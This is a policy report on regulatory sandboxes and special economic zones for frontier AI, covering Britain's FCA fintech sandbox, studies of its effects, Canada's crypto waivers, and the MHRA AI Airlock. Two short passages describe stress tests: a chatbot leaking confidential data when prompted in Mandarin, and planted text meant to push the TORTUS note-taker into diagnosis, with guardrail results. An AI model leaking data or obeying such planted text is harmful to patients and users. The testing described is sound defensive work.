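# Regulatory sandboxes and special economic zones as testing grounds for frontier AI

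## What are regulatory sandboxes and special economic zones, and how do they work?

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited programme in which selected firms test a product under a regulator's supervision. A special economic zone is a bounded territory in which a government replaces or eases some national rules on tax, trade, permits or business. Governments created zones to attract factories and foreign capital, and much later created sandboxes to help financial start-ups reach their first customers. Both now appear in proposals for governing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the systems built on them. Because a frontier model becomes ordinary within a year or two, a programme written for frontier AI will cover different systems over time.

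Supporters of sandboxes and zones usually have regulatory relief in mind, meaning any easing of legal duties or penalties, such as a waiver of a rule, a promise not to enforce it, or protection from fines. Every zone offers some relief, but sandboxes vary, and people who argue about them are often thinking of different programmes. An advisory sandbox gives a firm guidance and supervision but leaves every legal duty in force. A waiver sandbox suspends or changes specific duties for its participants.

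Official definitions do not clearly separate advisory sandboxes, which help firms follow existing rules, from waiver sandboxes, which relax the rules. The OECD's *Regulatory Sandboxes in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats a waiver as part of the definition. Participating firms obtain one, which gives them room to innovate. The OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*, which followed a November 2025 webinar with experts from seven countries, acknowledges that no definition is universally accepted. Its examples include Spain's pilot for the EU's AI Act, which mainly offered help turning the Act's requirements into practical steps. The UK Government's leaflet *Regulatory sandboxes* describes planned powers for regulators to ease or adjust rules temporarily so that businesses can test products in the market, with time limits and the ability to stop a test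 when risks emerge. Spain's pilot is close to a pure advisory sandbox and the British plan is a waiver sandbox, so an argument for one does not necessarily support the other.

Two more terms recur in the debate. Regulatory learning is knowledge from a test that a regulator can use to set or improve rules for everyone, including firms that never took part. Regulatory arbitrage means arranging where or how an activity is done so that stricter rules do not apply to it. Arbitrage need not be illegal, and firms often use it to avoid stricter rules while staying within the law. In a simple example from the World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020), one country refuses a financial technology ("fintech") firm a licence, and the firm reaches global markets through another country instead.

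### The legal sandbox and the technical sandbox

The World Bank traces the term "regulatory sandbox" to computing, where a sandbox is an isolated environment for running software that might do damage. Developers used sandboxes to run suspicious code or attack their own security products without endangering the surrounding machine or network.

Regulators use the word "sandbox" differently from software developers. In a typical financial sandbox, a company sells its product to real customers in the real market. The product isn't isolated, but the test has legal and commercial limits, such as a cap on the number of customers, money set aside for compensation, and a regulator who can end it. A technical sandbox isolates software through code and network settings and doesn't change the law. A developer can run a model in an isolated environment without telling any regulator, and a regulator can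 grant a waiver to a company whose model runs on the open internet. A frontier model described as "in a sandbox" therefore may or may not be contained.

The confusion is worse with AI because some programmes combine technical testing with regulatory dialogue. The Datasphere Initiative, a think tank that tracks sandboxes worldwide, calls sandboxes "operational" if they supply data, software or computing infrastructure for technical tests, and "hybrid" if they also include regulatory dialogue. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot focused more on technical testing. According to the OECD, it matched 17 organisations deploying AI, from nine countries, with 16 specialist testing firms. One chatbot handled English questions safely but leaked confidential information when testers wrote to it in Mandarin. Finding that fault required skilled testers and access to the system, but it is much less clear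 that it required any easing of the law. The same doubt applies to most claims about what can be learned from sandboxes.

### A firm's path through the British financial sandbox

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services in the United Kingdom, created the sandbox that other countries copied and popularised the name, though the World Bank dates the idea's arrival in financial regulation to 2012, when the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau launched Project Catalyst. The Treasury asked the FCA to study whether a sandbox was feasible, and in November 2015 the FCA published *Regulatory sandbox*, which proposed a "safe space" where businesses could test products without immediately facing all the usual regulatory consequences. Applications opened in June 2016. At first the FCA admitted firms in two batches a year, each with a six-month test period. Firms have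 been able to apply at any time since August 2021, according to McKee and Troullinou's *The Evolution of the FCA Sandbox* (2022).

A start-up with software that gives automated financial advice cannot simply test it on the public, because giving such advice is a regulated activity. This was one of the cases the FCA had in mind from the beginning.

A firm first has to qualify. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* set five tests: the product falls within the FCA's remit and targets the UK market, it is a genuine innovation, it offers consumers an identifiable benefit, the firm is ready to test, and the firm needs the sandbox's support. Helping people get round regulatory or fiscal obligations counts against a product, so the FCA screens for arbitrage when firms apply. A firm also weakens its case if it has a large compliance department, or a dedicated FCA supervisor who could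 answer its question. Big banks have taken part, but the criteria favour small companies that are unsure about the rules over rich ones that already understand them.

Selection currently has two stages, according to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*. Staff first decide, within two to three weeks, whether an application deserves full assessment. A panel of senior FCA decision makers then assesses those that do, which takes eight to twelve weeks. Firms rejected at the first stage cannot appeal. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) shows that 146 firms applied in the first two rounds. The FCA accepted 50, and 41 of those reached testing. The other nine accepted firms did not, for reasons such as failing to secure a partner they needed.

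An accepted firm gets a case officer and about four weeks to prepare its test. The FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters* requires the test plan to include a timeline with milestones, measures of success, limits on duration and on customers or transactions, safeguards, a risk assessment, and an exit strategy. Setting the measures of success in advance matters because a firm could otherwise call almost any result a success.

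The sandbox offers narrower regulatory relief than its reputation suggests. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* page states that the programme is "not regulatory exempt" and that anyone carrying out a regulated activity must still hold the right authorisation. The sandbox's tools range from advice to actual regulatory relief.

- *Steers and guidance.* Staff can point a firm to the relevant rules or give an informal steer, which the firm follows at its own risk. Individual guidance goes further and explains how the FCA would interpret a rule for that particular test. A firm that acts on it can expect the FCA not to take action against it.
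- *Restricted authorisation.* The firm becomes authorised, but only to run the agreed test, and it meets entry requirements scaled to that test. In the first year the FCA used this tool more than any other.
- *Waivers.* The FCA can waive or modify one of its own rules for the test. It cannot waive national or international law. By statute it must also be satisfied that the rule would be unduly burdensome or would miss its purpose in this case, and that waiving it would not harm the FCA's objectives.
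- *No-enforcement letters.* Where neither guidance nor a waiver will do, the FCA can promise not to take disciplinary action over the test. The promise ends with the test and leaves the firm's liability to consumers untouched.

By the definitions above, the FCA's sandbox is a mix of the advisory and waiver types. Much of what it offers is advice, and the relief it grants covers only the FCA's own rules and enforcement decisions. A broader waiver sandbox requires legislation, as the FCA acknowledged in 2015 when it listed changes to the law that the government might consider.

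The advice start-up will probably use a restricted authorisation. It will now negotiate how many customers it may serve and how they will be protected. The FCA standards suggest a test of three to six months, with a strict limit on size but enough customers to produce statistically relevant data. These two aims conflict, because a smaller test exposes fewer people to harm but is also less likely to reveal rare harms. A trial with 500 customers would have about a 95% chance of missing a harm that affects one customer in 10,000.

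Ordinary retail customers should not bear the risk of the test. They can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and a compensation scheme covers them if the firm fails. Sophisticated customers may in some cases agree to limit their claims, much as participants give informed consent in a clinical trial. In its 2015 plan, the FCA saw an ethical problem with relying on consent, and also thought it could make the results misleading, because cautious people would opt out and those who stayed would know they were in a test. It chose to decide on safeguards case by case.

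In one test of automated advice, the software sent each customer a report immediately but told them not to act on it until a second message arrived, so that a qualified adviser could check the recommendation first. The FCA's 2017 review also describes a company that promised to sell a customer's house within 90 days or lend the customer 95% of its market value interest-free. The FCA made the company hold extra capital against these possible loans. Firms sending money abroad through digital currencies had to guarantee full refunds if funds went missing. These safeguards all work because the possible loss is a sum of money that someone can estimate and set aside beforehand.

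Testing now normally lasts around six months. The firm then has three months to submit a final report on what it tested and found. If the test went well, the firm applies to have the restrictions on its authorisation lifted. Once the test ends, the firm must meet the ordinary rules, change the product or stop. The FCA requires every participant to have a plan for closing the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. One firm in the early rounds used its plan when too few customers signed up. The process from application to final report takes roughly nine months to a little over a year, excluding the time needed to obtain authorisation.

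The public sees only part of what this process produces. The FCA keeps proposals confidential and shares information outside the organisation only if the firm consents or the law requires it. Other firms learn from the FCA's summaries or from changes in its rules and guidance. Some useful lessons have little to do with the products being tested. For example, by watching its first participants, the FCA saw that banks were refusing accounts to whole classes of new company, especially those using digital currency technology. It learned this more from close contact with firms than from relaxing any rule.

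### How a zone differs

In a special economic zone, the same start-up registers a company at an address inside the boundary, pays the zone's authority for a licence, and receives the zone's whole package of lighter rules. It doesn't have to say whether its product is new, what it hopes to find out, or how many customers it will serve. The lighter rules apply throughout the zone to any firm that meets the general conditions of entry.

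Special economic zones differ in how much legal autonomy they have. The most limited ones offer relief from customs duties, a lower tax rate and quicker permits, while labour, product safety and criminal law still apply as before. A few have their own commercial courts and financial regulator. Charter cities, which are new cities or districts with wide power to set their own laws and institutions, have the most autonomy. As autonomy increases, a zone becomes more like a separate jurisdiction, and it matters more which national safety rules still apply there.

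Unlike a sandbox test, a special economic zone usually has no end date. Some of its tax breaks may expire, but its legal regime continues until a government repeals it. Repeal is hard because companies have built and hired in reliance on the rules, and zone laws or investment treaties often give them a legal claim if the rules change. Ending a sandbox test, by contrast, affects only one firm and its few customers.

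The zone firm also often has no duty to report results, whereas a sandbox firm must report to the regulator even if the results are unwelcome. Zone authorities do collect figures, usually on investment, jobs and exports, but these show whether the zone is succeeding as a business location, not what happened when a particular rule didn't apply. A government can still learn from a zone if it chooses to compare it with the rest of the country, and China's leaders treated their early zones as trials of market reform.

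A sandbox limits risk by keeping the test small. A zone's border helps contain risk from physical goods, because customs officers can apply national rules to whatever leaves, but software can leave without passing through customs. A company can train a model in a zone and serve users anywhere. Those users' protection then depends on the laws where they live and on whether anyone can enforce those laws against the company.

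A government can run a sandbox inside a special economic zone. Abu Dhabi Global Market is a financial free zone with its own courts and regulator, and it opened one of the earlier fintech sandboxes on the World Bank's list. A firm there can have the permanent relief that comes with being in the zone while it runs a temporary, supervised test in the sandbox.

### How far sandboxes have spread

By November 2020, there were 73 fintech sandboxes in 57 countries, including some that governments had announced but not yet opened, according to the World Bank's *Key Data from Regulatory Sandboxes across the Globe* (2020) and the longer study it accompanied. More than half dated from 2018 and 2019, and about 70% were in emerging and developing economies. In some countries, a regulator opened a sandbox, received no suitable applications, and closed it.

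A 2023 OECD paper counted about one hundred sandbox initiatives worldwide, by then including some for privacy law. The Datasphere Initiative's *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026) listed 263 sandboxes of all kinds in 93 countries, including 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries.

| Count | Published | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank | November 2020 | 73 in 57 countries | Fintech sandboxes, open or announced |
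| OECD | July 2023 | About 100 | Sandbox initiatives, including fintech and privacy |
| Datasphere Initiative | July 2026 | 90 in 39 countries | AI sandboxes, whether legal, technical or mixed |

These figures can't be read as a trend because each source counted something different. The Datasphere Initiative uses the widest definition, a controlled learning environment with conditions, timeframes and safeguards, which a programme can meet without a regulator easing any rules. Of the 90 sandboxes it counts, the Initiative classes 49 as regulatory, 23 as operational and 18 as hybrid. The earliest, from 2015, is a cloud computing platform run by the US Food and Drug Administration, which does not describe it as an AI sandbox. Japan's entry is a general technology sandbox that covers AI alongside blockchain and robotics.

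AI sandboxes have expanded steadily, with 13 launched in 2025 and eight in the first five months of 2026. The Initiative's count grew much faster, nearly tripling in under a year and a half from the 31 it found in February 2025. Most of that increase came from finding older programmes or counting them differently, since 69 of the sandboxes in the new data already existed by the end of 2024.

The total of 90 also doesn't show how many of these programmes have ever included a frontier model. Participants at the OECD webinar were still asking how public institutions could build the expertise to supervise sandboxes involving frontier-level systems.

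### Two hypotheses about relief

Governments justify sandboxes as a way to learn. The OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* says their purpose is to understand an innovation's opportunities and risks and to develop suitable rules for it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* adds that when regulators publish their findings, companies and public bodies outside the sandbox can learn too. This report uses the term "learning hypothesis" for the claim that, in return for granting regulatory relief, the public gets knowledge that improves the rules.

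In *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, describes the basic offer as a limited launch with fewer rules and less risk of enforcement. She argues that regulators learn little in return, because participants are unrepresentative and because close cooperation invites regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to see matters as the industry does. Regulators also face limits on sharing what they do learn. Extending her argument to frontier AI and to zones leads to the escape hypothesis, which is that regulatory relief mainly lets risky deployment avoid the rules, with learning as the pretext.

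Evidence that a regulator is learning from its tests would start with a finding about a product's behaviour or a rule's effect that the regulator did not already know. That finding should then be traceable to a changed rule, a piece of guidance or a refusal that binds firms outside the programme. A regulator that only loosens rules after its tests gives weaker evidence of learning than one that sometimes tightens them, since real experiments sometimes turn out badly for the product. The regulator should also publish its results so that outsiders can check them.

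The effect of the regulatory relief itself is the hardest to demonstrate. Some policy makers told the World Bank that regulatory change came from open engagement between regulators and innovators. If most of the learning comes from these conversations, an advisory sandbox could provide nearly all of it without the legal risk. Even good findings may not improve regulation. The OECD reports that Korea still finds it difficult to turn sandbox results into better regulation, despite its long experience with such experiments.

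The strongest evidence on the escape hypothesis is which duties a programme removes. Removing a safety test or a duty to report accidents would support the hypothesis far more than removing a duplicate form. The hypothesis would also gain support if firms chose a place because its rules were lighter, regulators renewed relief without asking for results, a product moved from a small trial to general use with the waiver still attached, or people outside the test bore its harms without compensation. Narrow waivers, enforced exits and firms losing their permission after a bad result would count against it.

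Both hypotheses can hold for the same programme, which might teach a regulator something useful while exposing people to a danger that the ordinary rules would have prevented. Both can also be false if the programme waives a rule that never constrained anyone, since the waiver then teaches the regulator little and adds little danger. Where few binding rules cover frontier models, there may be little to waive. The easiest figures to find, on funds raised and patents obtained by participating firms, do not show whether either hypothesis holds, because a firm can prosper whether or not its regulator has learned anything.

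## What has a decade of fintech sandboxes shown?

Britain's financial sandbox is the easiest to study because the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) publishes the names and entry dates of the firms it admits. Economists have matched those names to investment records and company accounts, so the best data are on what happened to those firms. Evidence on what regulators learned and how customers fared comes mainly from regulators' own reviews and a detailed study of Canada's sandbox for crypto platforms.

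### Effects on the firms that took part

The best-known study is *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), led by economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. It found that firms entering the FCA sandbox raised 15% more capital afterwards, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. Entry also increased survival and patenting.

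Comparing admitted firms with ordinary start-ups would not establish much, since the FCA picks firms that it considers innovative and ready to test, and investors might have backed those firms anyway. The team partly addressed this problem by comparing firms already in the sandbox with firms that the FCA admitted later. The first five groups of firms, or cohorts, entered between November 2016 and April 2019. The comparison works only if the cohorts are alike and if funding was not already rising faster among firms about to enter. The working-paper version, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), reports few differences between cohorts and no such trend.

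The sample is small, because only 56 of the 118 firms the FCA had accepted by then remained after the team removed large companies and firms with incomplete records. In an average quarter, a firm had a 6.1% chance of raising money, and entering the sandbox increased that by 3.1 percentage points, or about 50%. The team got similar results when it compared 54 sandbox firms with 158 outside firms of similar age, industry and location. The effect peaked in the third quarter after entry and faded after about two years.

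A firm that raises money 50% more often, in deals of the same size, raises 50% more in total, not the estimated 15%. The mismatch probably arises because Cornelli and colleagues measured funding as the logarithm of one plus the amount raised. This formula keeps the many quarters with no funding in the data, but it makes the size of the estimated effect depend partly on whether amounts are in dollars or thousands of dollars. The team also tried methods designed for data with many zeros and reached the same conclusion, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

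Smaller and younger firms gained most, and more of the money came from first-time and foreign investors. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less. The team infers that the sandbox gave investors information about a firm's quality and reduced the firm's cost of working out the rules. Funding rose in the first quarter after entry, before a six-month test could have produced a final result, so investors seem to have responded more to the FCA's decision to admit the firm than to anything the test revealed.

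Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same five cohorts and found no such boost. They wanted to separate two explanations for the success of sandbox firms. The FCA might admit companies that are already stronger, which they call screening, or the sandbox might make companies stronger, which they call momentum. For company i in industry j and period t, they estimated:

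Yᵢₜ = α + β EverAdmittedᵢ + γ AfterEntryᵢₜ + τ Zᵢₜ + δⱼ + δₜ + εᵢₜ

Y is an outcome, such as the number of employees or whether the company raised money that quarter. EverAdmitted equals 1 for any company that enters the sandbox at some point, even before it enters, and 0 for all others. AfterEntry equals 1 only after a company has entered. Z contains the company's age and whether it has its headquarters in London. The two δ terms account for differences between industries and between periods, and ε is the unexplained remainder.

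With everything else equal, the model predicts α for a company outside the sandbox, α + β for a sandbox company before it enters, and α + β + γ for the same company afterwards. So β measures screening, the gap between sandbox companies and outside companies before the sandbox could have helped anyone. The change after a company enters is γ, or momentum.

Hellmann and colleagues paired each sandbox company with one randomly chosen high-growth start-up from the same industry and founding year. They had 46 pairs for comparing company accounts and 38 for comparing fundraising. Sandbox companies averaged 22 employees, compared with 11 for the others. They also owed more and were more likely to raise money in a given quarter. None of the estimates of γ differed significantly from zero. The researchers concluded that screening mattered more than momentum.

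With so few pairs, though, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The estimate of γ for the chance of raising money in a quarter is −1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error from about −8 to about +6, which easily includes the BIS team's 3.1-point rise. The evidence for screening is also thin. It looks strongest when the regression leaves out AfterEntry, but β then mixes the two effects. With both terms included, only the difference in staff numbers remains significant in the main sample, even at the lenient 10% level. When the researchers compared sandbox companies only with one another, they found weak signs that assets and staff did grow after entry.

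| | Cornelli and colleagues | Hellmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox firms | 56 | 46 for accounts, 38 for fundraising |
| Compared with | Later entrants, then 158 matched outside firms | One matched outside firm each |
| Differences the model removes | Fixed traits of each firm, common trends | Industry, period, age, London base |
| Change in quarterly chance of raising money | Up 3.1 points | Down 1.4 points, not significant |

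Several differences in method could explain the disagreement. In its main estimates, the BIS team compared each firm with its own past, whereas Hellmann and colleagues removed only differences between industries, which leaves more noise. Hellmann and colleagues also followed companies for up to three years after entry, and their fundraising sample contains more than ten quarters per company on average, so a boost that fades after two years would shrink in their average. They also cite the BIS team's choice to let the effect of entry vary with a firm's characteristics.

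Hellmann and colleagues drew their comparison companies from Beauhurst, a database of start-ups that show signs of growth, such as having received an equity investment. Sandbox companies did not have to meet that standard, and fewer than half of them appear in the database. The comparison group was therefore unusually good at raising money. The two studies are compatible with a modest, short-lived funding boost for companies that were already somewhat stronger than their peers.

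### More start-ups in the same industries

Hellmann and colleagues found a clearer effect on companies that never took part. For each extra company entering the sandbox, roughly 10% more high-growth start-ups appeared in its industry two quarters later, and about 4% more companies outside the sandbox raised money four quarters later. No similar increases appeared in the quarters before a company entered, which suggests that entry was not just following an existing boom.

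The researchers suggest that newcomers copy solutions the regulator has already accepted. They give the example of an equity crowdfunding platform, which lets the public buy small stakes in start-ups. The platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify their own suitability through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect the FCA to accept the same method. If sandbox tests have this effect, firms outside the sandbox also benefit by learning something about how the regulator interprets its rules.

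The result is still a correlation, based on 23 industries for new companies and 18 for funding. Some founders who expect demand to grow may apply to the sandbox while others, expecting the same, prepare to launch without it. Only three of the eight estimates for later quarters were statistically significant, one of them weakly. If the spillover is real, comparing participants with outsiders in the same industry would understate the sandbox's benefit to participants, because the outsiders gained too.

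Funding and survival can be misleading measures of regulatory learning. A waiver may help a firm survive by sparing it a cost that its rivals bear. A sandbox that identified and stopped a dangerous product would score poorly on both measures, even though the regulator had learned something valuable. The BIS team acknowledged in a 2020 VoxEU column that it was too early to judge the effects on consumers or financial stability, but it saw the funding results as a reason for governments to keep experimenting.

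### What regulators and customers gained

The FCA's 2017 review of its first year relies heavily on the same kind of measure. Three quarters of the first cohort completed testing, and about 90% of those firms were moving towards a wider launch. At least 40% of the firms that completed testing received investment during or after their tests, but the review gives no figure for similar firms outside the sandbox. About a third changed their business model significantly because of what they found, which is better evidence that firms learned from the tests.

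Some tests also produced findings about the products. One firm sent money from Britain to South Africa through a digital currency. Every transfer took less than an hour, and by the firm's own comparison its best rates were 5% to 50% cheaper than the best alternative. Tests of this kind also revealed obstacles, including uncertain transfer times and swings in the currency's value. In another trial, a large firm and a start-up offered customers a tool that suggested when they could afford to save, and those customers saved at a significantly higher rate than a control group of comparable customers. The trial was unusual in allowing a fair comparison of how customers fared with and without the product.

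In its review, the FCA said it was too early for robust conclusions about competition. It also said it would use its insights in policymaking and supervision, but the review does not name a rule that the FCA changed because of a test. Most of the review's examples describe how a product might help consumers, and the tests were too small and short to show whether the benefit lasted.

Later official figures do little to fill the gap. The ScaleUp Institute's *FCA Regulatory Sandbox* (2024) reports that the FCA had approved 195 companies from more than 630 applications, but for results it still quotes the 90% figure from the first cohort. The FCA's *Theme 4* page, which covers 2025/26, reports 332 applications across its sandbox and two related services, a rise of around 89%, and treats this as a sign of continued support for innovation. The rise shows that firms value the services. *Innovation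 insights*, another recent FCA publication, describes what the FCA is learning from firms and aims to use it to strengthen policy. Allen concluded in 2025 that there was little, if any, hard evidence of better public welfare, and the newer figures on demand do not change that.

Live tests are also expensive to run. In 2019 the UN Secretary-General's Special Advocate for Inclusive Finance and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance reviewed early sandboxes, mainly to see whether they brought financial services to people who lacked them. According to Allen, the review found that regulators could answer most of the questions raised by sandbox tests without a live test. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources they would need. The review suggested that an innovation office, where staff answer firms' questions, could often achieve similar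 results for less money. It also favoured licensing rules scaled to a firm's risk, because these help every firm in the market, not just the few admitted to a sandbox.

Live tests can still be useful, and the review did not find otherwise. A conversation can establish which licence a savings app needs, but not whether the app makes people save more. The finding does mean that a regulator should be able to say what it hopes to learn from a live test that it could not learn by asking. Small jurisdictions also have difficulty finding enough firms. By Allen's count, Arizona's state sandbox had one participant in early 2025 and thirteen former participants from the previous five years.

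### The attempt at a global sandbox

Fintech firms often want to sell in several countries, so regulators tried to run tests together. The Global Financial Innovation Network (GFIN), which regulators launched in 2019, chose eight firms for an initial pilot. None of them produced a test plan that satisfied every jurisdiction involved, according to JD Supra, a legal news service.

GFIN's *The Global Financial Innovation Network Cross-Border Testing Initiative* (2022) describes the second attempt, which involved 23 regulators. The network introduced a single application form and gave each firm one lead regulator as its point of contact. It received 38 applications, from which nine firms passed the assessment and two reached a live test. One was Bedrock AI, whose software looks for signs of corporate crisis in company disclosures. The other, BR-AG, was developing a reporting template to help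 regulators monitor sustainability risks. Because both products were tools for regulators, members learned little from the first global sandbox about how financial products affect customers in different countries.

The main obstacle, which better paperwork could not remove, was that a firm had to meet the eligibility criteria of every regulator it applied to, and those criteria varied widely. Some regulators required a local licence or a licensed partner, and applicants who listed more than a dozen countries often had neither. The lead regulators also had a heavy workload because they handled questions from firms and from the other authorities. Allen found that no further cohort had followed by 2025. She points out that common legal standards would make joint testing easier but remove one reason governments open sandboxes, which is to look more welcoming than their neighbours.

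### Canadian crypto platforms that kept their special terms

Canada's crypto trading platforms, which often hold cryptoassets for investors, left their sandbox without having to meet the ordinary rules. They had a strong reason to enter it because broad prohibitions in Canadian securities law covered their business. Regulators used existing powers to waive or modify rules for one firm at a time.

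Sarro (2025), in *Sandbox Fictions*, found that regulators kept using these individual waivers long after the platforms had nominally left the sandbox. Nineteen platforms were operating under them when he wrote. The terms sometimes differed between platforms, and the regulators gave no public reason. In 2023 and 2024 the regulators also tolerated trading in stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a steady value, although their public statements suggested that this broke the terms.

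According to Allen, who draws on Sarro's study, the platforms still could not comply with the law when their time in the sandbox ended. Regulators could either enforce the ordinary rules, which would in practice have closed the platforms, or make the exemptions permanent. By then the platforms had customers and employees whom closure would have hurt, so enforcement was much harder than it would have been at the start.

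Some firms still operate under special regulatory terms. Newton's *Crypto Asset Statement The Sandbox SAND* (the Sandbox here is a cryptoasset) tells customers that the platform relies on a March 2026 decision granting it regulatory relief. Outside crypto, records from the CSA, the umbrella body for Canada's securities regulators, show that AngelList, an online platform for investing in start-ups, received its first sandbox decision in October 2016 and amended versions in 2018, 2019 and 2023.

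Canadian customers did gain some protection. Sarro credits the regulators with reducing the most serious danger, that a platform's managers would steal customers' assets or fail to safeguard them. The collapses of Canada's QuadrigaCX in 2019 and of FTX in 2022 had shown that this danger was real. He is more critical of how regulators dealt with other risks. The sandbox was supposed to give them early warning, but they tended to act when a risk resembled one they knew from traditional securities, or after customers had suffered enough harm to attract public attention.

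This is the strongest evidence from finance for the escape hypothesis, since products moved from a trial into general use with their waivers still in force. The waivers came with conditions, some of which protected people, so this was not simple deregulation. Sarro suggests that governments should decide when general rules must replace individual waivers, and should monitor products after the test has formally ended. He would also give sandboxes the same goals as ordinary regulation, so that regulators ask whether a new product offers a better way to protect investors instead of treating innovation as a goal in itself.

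### Allen's critique and the replies to it

Canada is one of several examples in Allen's case against sandboxes, and much of that case concerns which firms volunteer. Allen points out that firms that have designed their products to comply with existing law don't need a sandbox, and firms that believe the law doesn't apply to them have no reason to ask for one, so the regulator sees neither group. The regulator then narrows the pool further by choosing among applicants, often without clear criteria.

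Sandbox results can understate harm across a market if careful firms are more likely to enter. Suppose a market has 100 firms of equal size, of which 80 are careful and harm 0.5% of their customers, while the other 20 are careless and harm 5%. If only careful firms enter the sandbox, the regulator observes a harm rate of 0.5%, but the rate across the market is 1.4%. Testing with more customers would not correct this error. The screening that Hellmann and colleagues report may reassure investors, but it also means that regulators are not observing typical firms.

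Allen's second concern is regulatory capture. The risk grows when an agency gets most of its information from industry and its staff lack the technical knowledge to challenge it. A sandbox adds to this risk because the agency has chosen the firm and is partly responsible for its success. Allen borrows a term from the law professor Deirdre Ahern and warns that the regulator may become a "cheerleader". It may then be reluctant to impose costly safeguards or to end a test that is going badly. The firm also helps negotiate the terms of the test, and the people those terms are meant to protect may never see them.

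An agency that wants its own firms to do well may also be reluctant to tell other agencies about problems, particularly those that supervise rival firms. Allen compares this with the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators failed to discuss risks that cut across their separate fields. Confidentiality rules already restrict what outsiders can learn from a test, and this reluctance could keep findings even from officials who are allowed to see them.

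Competitors also complain about sandboxes. *The Sandbox Paradox*, a law review article, explains that a sandbox needs to offer some relief to be effective, but this relief can give admitted firms an advantage over similar firms outside. A regulator could reduce the advantage by offering the same terms to everyone, though the programme would then be closer to a general rule change than a test.

Supporters reasonably reply to the concern about selection that all regulators see a skewed sample, and that without a sandbox they mostly see firms that already hold a licence. The FCA's early participants were largely start-ups it had not yet authorised, so the sandbox let it observe part of the market earlier than it otherwise would have. A skewed sample can also be enough for some purposes, since one test can show that a particular fault is possible, though not how common it is.

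They can also reply that some questions can be answered only with real transactions. Hester Peirce, a commissioner at the US securities regulator, the SEC, made this case in May 2024 in support of a British sandbox for digital securities. She valued it as a source of real-world evidence on whether shared digital ledgers could make it simpler to issue, trade and settle securities without weakening investor protection. Years of correspondence with firms would not answer that question. Wolf-Georg Ringe, a law professor whom Allen quotes at length, adds that a regulator can adjust a sandbox much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. The argument is a good one, although in Canada the same flexibility allowed special terms to continue for years.

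Other replies are about economic growth. The City of London Corporation's *When regulation enables innovation*, a tenth-anniversary article, praises sandboxes for attracting capital and talent and for lowering the cost of responsible innovation. Allen would accept that firms benefit, but she objects that fintech had already attracted huge investment in countries with few sandboxes, including the United States, so a lack of funding was a poor reason to loosen protections there. She finds the case for sandboxes stronger in fields with little innovation, a point she takes from Cristie Ford and Quinn Ashkenazy, who studied sandboxes for legal services.

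The replies are weakest on capture. In their VoxEU column, the BIS team suggests that regulators share information and publish guidelines. This would help with secrecy and unfair advantage, but it would not make an agency more willing to stop a firm it had chosen. But so far the charge of cheerleading rests mostly on an argument about incentives and on the Canadian case. Researchers could test it by checking whether regulators punish former sandbox firms less often than similar firms for similar breaches. They could start with the FCA's public list of participants.

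## What has Britain's sandbox for medical AI found?

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the United Kingdom, has run a sandbox for medical AI, called the AI Airlock, since 2024. Software that uses AI for a medical purpose counts as a medical device under regulations from 2002, which were written mostly for products that behave the same way every time. The Airlock is meant to find where those regulations fit AI badly.

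About 40 developers applied for the pilot, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). The agency accepted five, of which four finished and one became insolvent. The second phase, which began in April 2025, drew 51 applications and had seven participants, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). Small companies made most of the applications in both rounds, though Philips and NHS England also took part.

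The Airlock is an advisory sandbox. Participants sign non-binding terms of engagement, and when the MHRA announced the first group, it said that selection was not regulatory approval. Neither programme report describes a waived duty. Products already on the market stay under the ordinary rules, and prototypes must meet them before launch. Utah's prescription pilots, by contrast, depend on waived rules.

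The agency uses three kinds of test. In a simulation, regulators, clinicians and developers work through scenarios in a workshop. In a virtual test, the developer runs the product on real or synthetic data in a controlled setting. In a "real-world" test, the product runs in the setting it was built for, or on data from it, but nobody uses the output to treat a patient. The term "real-world" overstates what happened in phase 2, when these tests used retrospective or synthetic data and did not involve a clinical investigation. Four of the seven participants in that phase took part only in workshops.

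### A note-taker that strays into clinical decisions

TORTUS transcribes a consultation and uses a large language model to write the clinical note. Its maker, Tortus AI, self-certified it as Class I, the lowest-risk category, in which no outside body checks the evidence. The company could do this because it presents TORTUS as a documentation tool. Software meant to inform diagnosis or treatment may belong in a higher class. The regulatory question was whether the language model could cause TORTUS to inform diagnosis or treatment without anyone intending it.

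The company tested two safeguards. The Shell compares the draft note with the transcript and removes or rewrites anything the transcript does not support. The Context Guardrail screens the extra text clinicians can type in, so that nobody can use it to request a diagnosis or a treatment plan.

For the virtual test, staff planted problematic text of this kind in simulated consultations. For the real-world test, the company ran 580 real consultations through a "shadow" copy of the system, with each safeguard on and off, while clinicians kept using the normal product. A second language model, GPT-5.2, then classified every passage unsupported by the source material according to whether it could change a diagnosis, change a prescription or otherwise affect a clinical decision. A single passage that could do any of these was enough to flag the whole note. The results appear in the MHRA's *AI Airlock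 Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026).

| Safeguards switched on | Simulated notes flagged | Real notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

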